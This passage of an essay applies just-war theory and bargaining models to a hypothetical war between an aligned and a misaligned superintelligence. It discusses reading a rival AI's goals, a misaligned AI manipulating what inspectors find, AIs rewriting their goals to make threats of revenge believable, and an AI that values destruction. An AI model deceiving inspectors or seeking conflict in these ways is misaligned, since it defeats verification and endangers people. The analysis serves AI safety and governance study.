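Such evidence is usually hard to assess because nobody can see an intention. McMahan remarks that if we had an "intentionometer", an infallible detector of other people's intentions and their strength, the moral and legal status of preventive defence would be profoundly different. A superintelligence might come close to having one, because an AI's mind is a program that another AI could in principle inspect. Would a goal read in this way count as manifest intent before the misaligned side had made any preparations?

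In the first of McMahan's two cases, an illness will soon leave you temporarily paralysed, and an old enemy tells you he'll kill you when you are helpless. You are certain he means it, the police won't help and you can't leave. He has made no plans and taken no steps towards killing you. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if nothing else will reliably save you, because by forming the intention he has made himself responsible for a great increase in your risk of being murdered. McMahan concedes that this view is unorthodox, since neither the law nor mainstream just-war theory treats intention alone as enough to justify force.

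The second case involves a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes. More than 99 percent of people who have it become serial killers, whatever treatment they get. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to isolate the boy for life. But doing so would wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his claim to be left alone. We would owe him compensation, perhaps including great efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible.

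A goal is more like the boy's genes than like the enemy's intention. If a system wants as many computers as possible, it will attack when attacking is the best way to get them and trade when trading is. On McMahan's account, the aligned side would have to find something more definite in its rival's mind to justify a strike, such as a settled decision to attack as soon as its chance of winning passes 60 percent. A general readiness to attack if that ever becomes the best option is a harder case. McMahan rejects the idea that soldiers are liable to be attacked because they would obey an order to fight an unjust war. He finds it far too permissive, since most people would obey. A system that would itself give the order is worse than an obedient soldier, but it still hasn't decided to attack anyone.

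Walzer requires active preparation as well as a settled decision to attack. McMahan's position is stronger if the aligned side really can be certain of the decision, particularly against a rival that could convert all its factories to weapons in an afternoon. But a mind that knows an enemy is reading it has good reason to manipulate what the enemy finds, and evidence of preparations helps catch misreadings. The intentionometer would also often make preventive war unnecessary, even as it made such a war easier to justify. If each side can read the other well enough to be sure of a plan to attack, each can probably also verify a promise not to.

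### How growth creates a motive for war

Although growth doesn't justify a first strike, it can make one pay. In the running example, suppose the misaligned side is improving faster than its rival, so that p will fall from 0.7 now to 0.4 later. A war now would still give the aligned side 0.56 of the resources on average. If it waits, the misaligned side will be able to expect 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 from fighting and won't settle for less. The most the aligned side could then get is

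1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

So even the best later settlement is worse for the aligned side than war now. The worst such settlement would give it only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is what it could expect from fighting then. The misaligned side hasn't threatened anybody and may not want to fight.

War now beats the best later settlement only when p will fall by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the example. If p fell only to 0.5, the best later settlement would be worth 0.6, and waiting could be the better choice. More destructive weapons also weaken the motive for war now. With d at 0.3 and p still falling to 0.4, war now would be worth 0.49 and the best later settlement 0.58.

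These figures count only what the aligned side would hold. Suppose it also values its rival's use of resources, at v times the value of its own use. War now is then worth 0.56 + 0.24v and the best later settlement 0.52 + 0.48v, so war is better only if v is below one sixth. A state that cared only about its own holdings would fight over the difference of 0.04, but an aligned side that valued its rival's use of resources at a fifth of its own would not.

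#### Why the rival's promise doesn't help

Both sides could do better by agreeing now than by fighting. If the misaligned side promised to leave the aligned side 0.6 forever, it would keep 0.4, more than the 0.24 it could expect from a war today. But once p has fallen to 0.4, the misaligned side could expect 0.48 from fighting, and nobody could hold it to its promise. The aligned side can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust even a sincere promise.

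This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them can't be relied on to keep it later. The political scientist James Fearon made it one of his main explanations of war in 1995, and Goldstein, drawing on later work by Robert Powell, stresses that it can lead to war even when both sides have perfect information. The rising side may also strike first if it expects an attack.

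Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often bargain their way through a continuous shift. When the shift is slow, the rising side can make concessions in stages, each of which the declining side can use before the balance moves again, but a sudden jump leaves no time for this. Political scientists have linked several such jumps to an increased chance of war, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904. Goldstein expects jumps from AI because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as systems get larger, though researchers dispute how abruptly, and because AIs may speed up their own improvement. He is writing about humans and AIs, where it is easy to guess which side will be rising. Between two superintelligences, each might fear that the other was one discovery away from a decisive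 lead. The temptation to strike would be greatest early on, when the rival had few settlements to destroy.

#### What would remove the motive

Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities. In the example, the cap would have to keep p from falling below 0.45. He is pessimistic about bargaining over an AI's right to improve itself, because any compromise that allows some improvement also allows some shift in power. That is true, but the example suggests that the two sides can accept a fall in p of up to 0.25, provided that the aligned side can count on a good settlement afterwards and that each side can check what the other is building.

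The misaligned side could also hand over resources in advance. Suppose it gives up 0.36 of the total today, in a region that the aligned side can hold against any later attack, leaving 0.64 in dispute. Even if the aligned side then gets the worst later settlement, 0.32 of that remainder, it ends up with about 0.565, slightly more than it would expect from war now. The misaligned side keeps about 0.435, far more than its 0.24. This works only if the region is secure, since a stronger rival could otherwise take it back. A jointly built enforcer like Consensus-1 would instead address the same problem by making the original promise believable.

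### Whether fear of a stronger rival can justify war

If no such remedy is available, the aligned side knows that by waiting it will lose something it could have kept by fighting. In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban argues that this can't be a general licence to fight. He considers a rule that lets any state go to war against an emerging threat whenever fighting now looks better than fighting later. He judges the rule by what would happen if states mostly followed it, and finds that it would permit far too many wars. During the Cold War it could have justified a first strike by either superpower, and today it would do the same for almost any pair of hostile neighbours.

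The extra wars would also rest on the sort of judgement that people are worst at. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and few think most clearly when the stakes are this high. Even the rival's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years, and once the war has begun, nobody will find out whether they would have attacked. The rule also creates threats, because if I may attack you on the grounds that you might become dangerous, I am already a danger to you, and the same rule lets you attack me. Luban adds that governments would exaggerate threats to justify wars under the rule, but he puts less weight on this because his other objections hold even for governments acting in good faith.

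Luban's worry about the number of wars is somewhat weaker when there are only two parties, though one war between them could do more damage than all the wars in history. A superintelligence may also forecast much better than a cabinet. But the objection that the rule creates threats becomes stronger. The misaligned side would learn that the aligned side regards its rival's growth as grounds for attack, which would give it an excellent reason to prepare for war even if it had been undecided.

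Luban makes an exception for rogue states. He has in mind regimes like Hitler's, which preached aggression from the start, glorified violence, practised it, and then rearmed. A state seriously threatened by such a regime may fight a preventive war, but third parties may not fight one on its behalf. He limits the exception to physical threats to a people and its homeland. Threats to a country's interest in becoming richer don't qualify, nor do threats whose gravity is unrelated to the deliberate actions of the state that poses them.

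In the power-shift example, the aligned side stands to lose future galaxies, which is closer to losing future wealth than to an attack on people's homes. It could invoke Luban's exception if its rival had a record of violence and was acquiring the means to kill the people in the aligned side's care. Strange goals and rapid growth wouldn't be enough. The aligned side may reply that a rival strong enough to take the galaxies will be strong enough to take the homes as well. That reply is fair, but it concerns only the rival's capacity, which Luban's exception doesn't treat as sufficient.

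#### Killing those who have done nothing yet

McMahan considers the people a preventive war would kill. They are usually soldiers in their barracks, who may know nothing of their government's plans and may leave the army before it acts on them. Most of them resemble the boy with the dangerous genes. McMahan finds it plausible that volunteers share responsibility because they enlisted, but conscripts would still bear very little and some of the dead would bear none. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but hardly ever is in practice.

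Both of his practical objections are weaker against a superintelligence that is a single mind. It has no conscripts, because the mind that plans the attack also carries it out. Its behaviour may also be easier to predict than that of a state, whose policy depends on many officials with conflicting aims. But if the misaligned side also runs lesser minds, the objection about innocent targets applies in full.

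An earlier offence can strengthen the case. McMahan imagines a violent husband who is holding his wife captive and will go overseas in two days. Two days of captivity wouldn't justify killing him, but he is also likely to kill her before he leaves, and McMahan thinks the two threats together do justify it. The earlier offence must itself be something that can justify defence, and it must make him responsible for the greater danger. Tax fraud, for example, wouldn't count. A misaligned side would meet both conditions if it seized another 0.1 of the resources in breach of an agreement and built bases there for an invasion. The aligned side could then weigh the danger from the bases together with the theft.

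McMahan also defends a preventive strike that did not lead to war. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor shortly before it was due to start up. Attacking it afterwards would have released radioactive material on a catastrophic scale. Israel chose a Sunday, when the French engineers were away, and McMahan writes that nobody was hurt, although other accounts report eleven deaths. A strike by machines on machines could come much closer to hurting nobody. Destroying one unfinished weapon with nobody inside it is far easier to defend than a war for the galaxies, as long as the aligned side has good reason to think that its rival won't respond by starting such a war.

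#### Existential risk as a ground for force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He argued that the world should be ready to act preemptively as a last resort. In his example, molecular nanotechnology makes it possible to build self-replicating machines that could destroy all life, and building them is much easier than defending against them. Most countries agree to regulate the technology, but a few refuse. Bostrom thinks the others should first try persuasion and pressure, and must use force if those fail. He considers even the decision to develop such a technology without adequate regulation an act of aggression, because it endangers everyone else even more than firing nuclear missiles in random directions would. The attackers should use no more force than necessary, and they might owe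 the country's people compensation.

Bostrom calls this preemption, but it is prevention, since nobody is about to attack. His argument is persuasive for the case he describes, where the dangerous activity will probably kill everyone and the rule against it applies to all. It is less persuasive when the aligned side is growing too and does not offer to limit itself. His definition of the danger is also so broad that it could cover a misaligned side that peacefully settled most of the galaxies, since this would permanently reduce humanity's potential. Calling that side an aggressor for this reason alone would repeat the argument from better use.

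*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, resembles the scheme Bostrom proposed for a different technology. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Owners of more than sixteen top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Enforcement would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, then move to disrupting a project, with military action only after diplomacy had failed. The agreed limit matters for judging a first strike because, under Walzer's test, an arms build-up that breaks such a limit counts as a threat. A country that signed and then secretly trained a superintelligence would therefore count as a threat. Against a country that never signed, the coalition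 would have to rely on Bostrom's argument. Two superintelligences could similarly agree to limits on both sides and to mutual inspection.

### When each side fears the other's first strike

War can also break out when neither side expects to decline, if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other from behind. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to humans and AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). In their model, the two sides are by default in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. They propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would have more to gain from trade than from attack.

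The running example can produce the same dilemma. Suppose that p is 0.7 if both sides strike at once, 0.85 if only the aligned side strikes and 0.55 if only the misaligned side does. Their current settlement gives the aligned side 0.66. In each cell below, the first number is the aligned side's expected share and the second is the misaligned side's.

| | Misaligned side waits | Misaligned side strikes |
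|---|---|---|
| Aligned side waits | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.44, 0.36 |
| Aligned side strikes | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.56, 0.24 |

Each side gets more by striking than by waiting, whatever its rival does. If both strike, the aligned side gets 0.56 and the misaligned side 0.24, and a fifth of the total is lost. No division of the total would remove the incentive to strike, because the aligned side can expect 0.68 from striking alone and the misaligned side 0.36. These add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide. The remedy is to make surprise less valuable. If striking alone moved p by only 0.05 in either direction, the aligned side could expect 0.60 from doing so and the misaligned side 0.28. Any settlement that gave the aligned side between 0.60 and 0.72 would then leave neither side with a reason to strike.

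First-strike instability makes preemption hard to judge, because each side may really be about to attack, but only because it expects the other to. Luban borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's image of my shooting you in self-defence to stop you from shooting me in self-defence. An aligned side that sees weapons being readied may have good evidence of an imminent attack and still share the blame for it. McMahan discusses someone who makes a threat he doesn't mean to carry out, and whose victim believes it and moves to defend himself. McMahan thinks the bluffer generally may not fight back, since his own wrong caused the danger. Similarly, an aligned side that had announced a right to attack growing rivals would have a weak claim to self-defence against a rival that believed the threat. Before striking, it would at least have to withdraw the threat and give its rival time to stand down.

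### Preventive war under the name of preemption

A government planning a preventive war has an obvious reason to call it preemptive. In September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration published a security strategy in which it promised to act preemptively "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration described this as adapting the idea of an imminent threat to modern enemies. McMahan, following the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, replies that the strategy abandons the idea. In June 2025 Israeli officials called their attack on Iran a preemptive strike, although a war to stop a country from developing nuclear weapons is normally preventive.

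A superintelligence could also present prevention as preemption, and do it more skilfully, so an outsider judging its case should start with the alleged attack. Someone who expects an attack can usually say roughly what it will consist of, where it will fall and what the enemy has done to prepare it. If the case rests mostly on the rival's nature and ambitions, it is a case for prevention.

It also helps to ask why the strike is urgent. In the power-shift example, the aligned side must act soon because its chance of winning, p, is falling. If it would have no reason to strike this year with p staying at 0.7, then the urgency comes from a shrinking opportunity to win, not from an imminent attack.

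Another check is whether the same evidence would also justify an attack by the other side. McMahan recalls that the Bush administration relied mainly on three claims about Iraq: it had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening the United States. Critics immediately pointed out that the United States also had such weapons and such a history, and that it habitually threatened Iraq. If the aligned side's evidence is that its rival is armed, growing and unwilling to rule out war, the misaligned side could present the same evidence against it. The aligned side would need evidence that applies only to its rival, such as a fleet already moving towards inhabited planets.

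The choice of targets may be the clearest sign of whether a strike is preemptive or preventive, because it is hard to disguise. To stop an imminent attack, the aligned side would have to hit the weapons that are ready to launch. If its plan begins with research stations, shipyards and new settlements, it is trying to stop its rival from growing.

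## Testing last resort: would a settlement do instead?

A side with a just cause may still have no right to fight for it. In the earlier example of the broken agreement, the misaligned side seized another 0.1 after a 60–40 division. Suppose it is now building invasion bases there. Before going to war, the aligned side has to consider whether it could recover the 0.1 and make it secure some other way.

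### What "last" can mean

Thomas Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that last resort forbids a war if less destructive means, such as diplomacy, could have achieved its benefits. Aloyo reports in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015) that many people think a government must also first try the promising peaceful options for a reasonable time and see them fail.

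"Last resort" cannot literally mean the last possible option. Aloyo quotes Walzer as always wanting to see diplomacy tried before war, but Walzer also argued in *Arguing About War* (2004) that governments never reach the last resort, since they can always do something else or do the same thing again. Two minds that expect to live for billions of years could keep negotiating until the stars in dispute had burned out.

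Last resort makes more sense as a necessity requirement, like the one for self-defence. In the simple version, a defensive harm is necessary if you couldn't have stopped the attack by harming the attacker less. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, finds several faults in this version, including that it ignores bystanders. If you can stop an attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg, and the shot at the leg might also hit someone behind her, you should aim for the arm. Lazar therefore counts harm to everyone, but gives harm to a bystander more weight than harm to the attacker.

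The simple version also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose you shot an attacker when you could have pressed a hidden button under your desk to raise a barrier between you, but you had no way of knowing about the button. Lazar thinks we should judge you by the evidence you had. Somebody with perfect knowledge could nearly always disable an attacker without killing her, so a standard that assumed such knowledge would forbid almost all killing in self-defence. Ignorance excuses less for a superintelligence, because it can search through far more options than a frightened person can and should find more of the alternatives to killing.

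Lazar's last correction concerns the chance of success. If disarming the attacker works half the time and shooting her works nine times in ten, you can't choose the gentler option without weighing that difference. Lazar compares the options directly and counts the more harmful one as necessary only if the extra protection it gives the victims justifies the extra harm. A settlement can therefore be less reliable than victory and still make war unnecessary, as long as the extra security from winning isn't worth a fifth of everything and the lives that the war would take.

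Aloyo would drop last resort altogether. He argues that most versions of it can require a peaceful policy that hurts more innocent people than a violent one would, and that the best version repeats part of the proportionality test. His first objection holds for any version that always ranks peaceful measures above violent ones. For example, cutting off the energy supply of a region full of minds that can suffer might be much worse than destroying one unfinished weapon.

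The second complaint is less convincing. Lazar imagines a defender who saves ten people but harms one bystander. That harm could be proportionate, but it would still be wrong if the defender could have saved them without harming anyone. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, who also treats last resort as a kind of necessity, objects to merging distinct parts of a justification in a theory meant to guide action. Aloyo could reply that a complete account of proportionality already compares a war with every alternative, in which case the disagreement is mostly about which test should include the comparison.

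### The alternatives to war

The aligned side has five main alternatives, which it would naturally consider in this order:

- Negotiation: it demands the stolen galaxies back, explains what it will do otherwise and listens to the reply.
- An agreed division: the two sides restore the 60–40 split or settle on another one, with some means of enforcing it.
- A merger of goals: they replace themselves with a single system that pursues both sets of goals.
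- Containment: the aligned side leaves its rival in place but blocks any further expansion.
- Defence without attack: it fortifies what it holds and fires only on whatever comes in.

Lango adds mediation, nonviolent action and peacekeeping missions for conflicts on Earth. Mediators and peacekeepers would have to be strong enough for two superintelligences to respect them. Nonviolent action works best against a ruler who depends on the people resisting, and the misaligned side probably doesn't depend on anyone.

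Containment and defence avoid a war but may take a lot of resources, because they have no natural end. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state may prefer a war to maintaining forever the forces that deter an attack. If each superintelligence permanently devoted a fifth of its resources to weapons, the two would waste 0.2 between them, as much as the war would destroy. An aligned side with 0.6 could use only 0.04, or one fifteenth of its holdings, before it had less than the 0.56 it could expect from fighting. But fortifications don't kill people who stay away from them, and the two sides can later agree to build fewer.

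### Why a better deal than war normally exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two people dividing $100. They can split it peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In the running example, as in Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. Neither side will accept less than it can expect from war, which is p(1 − d), or 0.56, for the aligned side and (1 − p)(1 − d), or 0.24, for its rival. The aligned side can therefore get at most 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 from a settlement.

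Any division that leaves the aligned side between 0.56 and 0.76 is therefore better for both sides than war. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. (Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the rival's minimum.) The range is 0.2 wide, equal to the share d that war would destroy. The two sides' expected shares from fighting add up to 1 − d, whatever their relative strength, so avoiding war always leaves d to divide between them. A change in p moves the range up or down without changing its width.

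The original 60–40 agreement lies inside the range. Now that the misaligned side has seized 0.1, the aligned side has 0.5, less than the 0.56 it could expect from a war. If the aligned side is really prepared to fight, the misaligned side should give the galaxies back, since it would have 0.4 under the restored agreement and could expect only 0.24 from a war.

If the two sides can find and enforce such a division, war fails the test of last resort, because the aligned side can get at least as much as it could expect from fighting, without a war that destroys a fifth of everything.

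This conclusion depends heavily on enforcement, because a settlement nobody can rely on brings back the commitment problem. Suppose the restored agreement might collapse later, after p has fallen to 0.4, when the aligned side could expect only 0.32 from a war. If q is the chance that the agreement holds, the aligned side's average share is 0.6q + 0.32(1 − q), which exceeds 0.56 only if q is above about 86 percent. With a better settlement of 0.66, q would need to be only about 71 percent. An aligned side that also counted the people the war would kill should accept a less reliable deal than these figures require.

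Fearon's result assumes only that p has a true value, that the stakes are divisible, and that neither side has a taste for gambling. Caution makes agreement easier. If both sides valued resources by their square root, so that four times as many galaxies were only twice as good, the aligned side would accept any share above 0.39 and its rival any share above 0.07. The range of settlements acceptable to both would be more than twice as wide. Elara-3 is an extreme example of such caution. The least the aligned side ought to accept also depends on v.

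### What can make the range disappear

#### Secrets and bluffing

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose d is 0.2, the aligned side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, and the misaligned side puts its own at 0.6. The aligned side then wants at least 0.56 and the misaligned side at least 0.48. Those shares add up to 1.04, so no division will satisfy both. At this value of d, the same problem arises whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25.

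Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. If they disagree, each must know something that the other doesn't. They can't always settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, because each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is. A side with a secret weapon may instead have to seem weaker than it is, because revealing the weapon could make it useless.

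Uncertainty can also tempt a side to bargain too hard. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the misaligned side is weak and would win three wars in ten, and a 30 percent chance that it is strong and would win 45 in a hundred. A weak rival will accept anything above 0.24, but a strong one needs 0.36. If the aligned side demands 0.75, a weak rival gives in and a strong one fights, in which case the aligned side can expect 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. Its average share is

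0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.657.

If the aligned side asks only for the old agreement, either kind of rival accepts, and the aligned side gets 0.60. If it cared only about its average share, it would make the harsher demand and run a 30 percent risk of war. The last-resort test rules out that demand, because the just cause was to recover the stolen 0.1, and returning to the 60–40 split would do that without war. Anyone judging the war would therefore have to consider what the aligned side asked for in the talks, as well as whether it held talks at all.

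Learning more about an enemy doesn't always lead to peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions partly because it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It went to war after becoming increasingly sure that he wanted more than it would ever give. The aligned side could learn the same thing about its rival if the rival accepted each settlement and then seized more. At some point, further talks could no longer secure the aligned side's cause.

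#### Measuring an unfamiliar enemy

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about their relative strength more than human enemies do. A score on an AI benchmark doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, where there is little experience, and biological weapons may do nothing to a machine. The plans of AI systems are hard to read, their behaviour in new situations is hard to predict, and they may make decisions in nanoseconds. The two sides have never fought each other. They may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who think of AIs as obedient tools may assume that victory is certain. All this uncertainty makes a bluff more likely to work.

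Two superintelligences would avoid some of these problems. Neither is likely to mistake the other for a tool, and each should understand minds like its rival's better than humans do. But they would have no earlier war between galaxies to learn from, and their information about each other would still be out of date because light takes so long to travel between galaxies.

The two sides could test their estimates by running the war in a simulation that both have checked, or by fighting a real trial war over 1 percent of the resources. The trial war would destroy about 0.2 percent of all the resources if it destroyed the same proportion of what was contested as the full war would. Either test would help only if the loser accepted the result. Each side would also have a reason to keep its best weapon out of the trial, so the trial might not show how the full war would go.

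Goldstein's restriction to parties of comparable power also matters here, because fighting destroys less as the gap in power grows. If the aligned side had a 99.9 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only a thousandth of the resources, any deal that gave the aligned side about 99.8 to 99.9 percent of them would be better for both sides than war. But such a deal would save the aligned side almost nothing, so self-interest would give it little reason to bargain. The moral test would still apply, because a war that does the winner little harm can kill everyone on the other side.

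#### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some disputes are over something that can't be divided, but Fearon doubts that they explain many wars. He mentions the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, where only one prince could become king. In such disputes, states can usually offer money or concessions on another issue, or leave the matter to chance. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting over them.

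Powell shows why a lottery is better than a war even when the prize can't be split. If the aligned side's chance of winning the draw is 0.7, the same as its chance of winning a war, it gets 0.7 on average instead of the 0.56 it would get from war, and its rival gets 0.3 instead of 0.24. The difficulty is making the loser hand over the prize, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as another form of the commitment problem.

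The two sides could easily divide galaxies between them. Control of a single machine that could attack everybody else would be harder to share, though they could agree to dismantle it. The aligned side should be reluctant to accept a settlement that gambles with the lives of the people in its care, but a war would gamble with those lives at the same odds and cause more destruction.

#### A rival that wants destruction

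Fearon's result also depends on both sides losing something by fighting. He makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Few human leaders plausibly do, but a misaligned superintelligence could.

Suppose the misaligned side wants as many galaxies as possible destroyed, no matter whose they are. A war would destroy 0.2 of them immediately, and the misaligned side could expect to win another 0.24 and destroy those afterwards, for a total of 0.44. It would therefore refuse any settlement that gave it less than 0.44 to destroy in peace. That leaves the aligned side at most 0.56, exactly what it could expect from war, so the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. The same happens if the misaligned side wants only to leave its rival with as little as possible, since it would then reject any deal that gave the aligned side more than 0.56.

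Indifference to people doesn't rule out a settlement. DeepCent-2, which wants computers for its endless research, would lose by burning galaxies, so it has strong reason to make a deal. Before the aligned side concludes that its rival won't accept any deal, it needs evidence that the rival values destruction itself, not just that it doesn't care about people.

### Would superintelligences always settle?

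Some people think these obstacles hinder humans but would not hinder superintelligences. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the idea in a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. A newly built superintelligence assumes that an older and stronger one exists and starts designing terrible weapons to bargain with. It then simulates the older one, which had the same fear when it was new. Since neither could know at the start that it was the strongest, each benefits from promising mercy to the weaker in return for the same promise. The stronger might then leave the weaker alone in its own star system, or the two might perform a "values handshake", in which both adopt an average of their values.

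Alexander returned to the idea in a later essay, which the discussion site LessWrong quotes in its entry on such handshakes. He imagines one AI that wants to make paperclips and another that wants to make thumbtacks. If they fought, each could lose everything, both would waste resources, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. The loser might even destroy the universe out of revenge. If both can predict who would win, they also have little reason to fight to find out. So if the odds are 60–40, they could replace themselves with one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This can be better than dividing the territory, because the merged AI could use each resource for whichever product it suited best.

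In the running example, the equivalent 70–30 merger would be worth about 0.7 to the aligned side, well inside the bargaining range. But an AI that maximizes a weighted average of the two sides' goals may not divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose the merged AI counts each paperclip as 0.6 of a point and each thumbtack as 0.4, and the same piece of metal can make one of either. It will score highest by making only paperclips, leaving the thumbtack side with nothing. To make a 60–40 division score highest, the designers would need a different formula, such as the share of metal used for paperclips, raised to the power 0.6, multiplied by the share used for thumbtacks, raised to the power 0.4.

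A merger may also be harder to justify morally than a division. If the misaligned side's goals involve creating minds that suffer, a division would allow it to create them in its own territory, but after a merger the aligned side's successor would be creating them.

With d at 0.2, an AI that simply wants as many paperclips as possible would prefer war to a guaranteed half of the universe only if its chance of winning were above 62.5 percent. A reader commenting on the story objected that such an AI would take a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe over the guaranteed half, but that is true only if the winner loses nothing in the war.

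Another reader, Luke Perrin, raised the more serious worry that the split might depend on what each side can destroy. If the weaker AI could ruin 99 percent of the stronger one's systems, he expected the two to divide everything equally. In the running example, if the misaligned side built weapons able to destroy 0.6 of all resources, the aligned side's expected share from war would fall from 0.56 to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If last resort obliged the aligned side to accept anything better than war, the misaligned side could increase its own share by building more destructive weapons. But the aligned side need only accept an alternative that secures its just cause. Giving resources to a rival that will return with more destructive weapons and larger demands does not secure that cause for long.

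Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a superintelligence might want to change its goals, because different goals could make it better at cooperating, bargaining and keeping promises. This would work only if other agents could at least partly observe its goals. However, they also list threats and blackmail among the possible benefits. A superintelligence could give itself a sincere desire for revenge so that others would believe its threats, and it would then be harder to make peace with.

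Each side would also need proof that the other had changed. An enemy could send a fake program. The two sides would be safer building the successor together and checking every part, as the AIs do with Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, though one of them could still hide a fleet.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) give two possible reasons why very capable AIs might fight anyway, in the introduction to *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. One is that there may be no outcome that all the AIs prefer to conflict, as with the rival that wants galaxies destroyed. The other is that even if they all prefer some other outcome, AIs capable of fighting a war may not be capable of avoiding it. For example, a system might be brilliant at designing weapons but have no way of proving what it will do in a thousand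 years.

Alexander's argument is less opposed to theirs than it may seem, because he proposes the merger only for superintelligences "that trusted each other". Greater intelligence probably makes it easier to find a good division and may make promises easier to verify. But it doesn't remove a preference for destruction, and it helps liars as well as inspectors. So the aligned side can't assume that a deal is available, but it must offer to open its own systems to inspection before declaring one impossible. If it refuses in order to protect its secrets, its refusal is part of the reason no settlement can be verified.

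### What patience costs

Talks take time, and while they go on the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the limit of what we could ever reach at about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of waiting brings that limit roughly one light year closer. Because volume depends on the cube of the distance, the yearly loss is

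3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion.

If there are twenty billion reachable galaxies, delay would lose three or four of them a year. Talks would have to go on for a little over a billion years before the delay lost as much as a war that destroyed 0.2 of the total. A single exchange of messages across our galaxy would take 200,000 years and lose less than 0.004 percent of the total.

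Bostrom came to a similar view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that every second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that a utilitarian should still accept more than ten million years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The resources will last for billions of years, so whether anyone uses them well matters far more than how soon they start.

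The misaligned side could cost its rival much more than the expansion of space does. Suppose the two have no agreement yet, their home stars are 100 light years apart, and each spreads in every direction at nearly the speed of light, keeping whatever it reaches first. If they start together, each gets half of the distant galaxies. If the misaligned side starts h years earlier, the aligned side gets only

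(1 − h/100) ÷ 2.

If the misaligned side has a head start of 40 years, the aligned side is left with 0.3. It has lost 0.2, as much as a billion years of cosmic expansion would take away. A head start of 100 years leaves it with nothing. If both sides start from the same solar system with equally fast ships, even a one-year head start lets the misaligned side reach every galaxy first.

This loss comes from keeping ships at home during the talks, and the aligned side doesn't have to keep them there. It can settle unclaimed galaxies while it negotiates, or it can propose that both sides stop launching ships until they reach a deal, with each allowed to check that the other has stopped. If the rival gets ahead anyway, that isn't a just cause for war.

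Delay matters more when it makes a just cause harder to secure. In the case of the broken agreement, the misaligned side could use the talks to finish its invasion bases in the stolen galaxies. The aligned side should ask it to stop building there while they negotiate. If it refuses, and the aligned side couldn't defend its inhabited systems against the finished bases, the aligned side can keep negotiating only until the bases are about to become too strong to remove.

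## Estimating the chance of success

Suppose talks have failed. The misaligned side still holds the stolen tenth, and its bases there will soon be too strong to remove. The aligned side has a just cause and no gentler way to achieve it, but it may fight only if it has a reasonable chance of success. In the running example, its chance p of winning everything that survives the war is 0.7, but its cause covers only the stolen tenth and whatever is needed to secure it.

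### What counts as success

Writers on this test usually take success to mean achieving the just cause, as McInerney notes in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*. A side at war might be trying to survive, to keep the share it has, to take some of its rival's share, or to eliminate the rival. Its chances can differ widely between these aims, even in the same war. Suppose the aligned side has a 0.95 chance of surviving, 0.85 of keeping its share, 0.3 of retaking the stolen tenth and 0.02 of eliminating the rival. If it goes to war over the stolen tenth, its chance of success is 0.3, and it can't cite its 0.95 chance of surviving instead.

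A government can also pass the test by lowering its aim. An essay in Public Discourse (2023) calls both "reasonable hope" and "success" murky concepts, and argues that Ukraine had already succeeded by surviving and could plausibly fight its way to a better settlement. Survival is a fair measure of success for a country resisting conquest, but it would be a poor one for a side that started a war to regain territory.

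Nobody has set how high the chance of success must be. Lang reads "reasonable" as "not very low" and notes that international law doesn't include the test.

### Millidge's war between two galaxies

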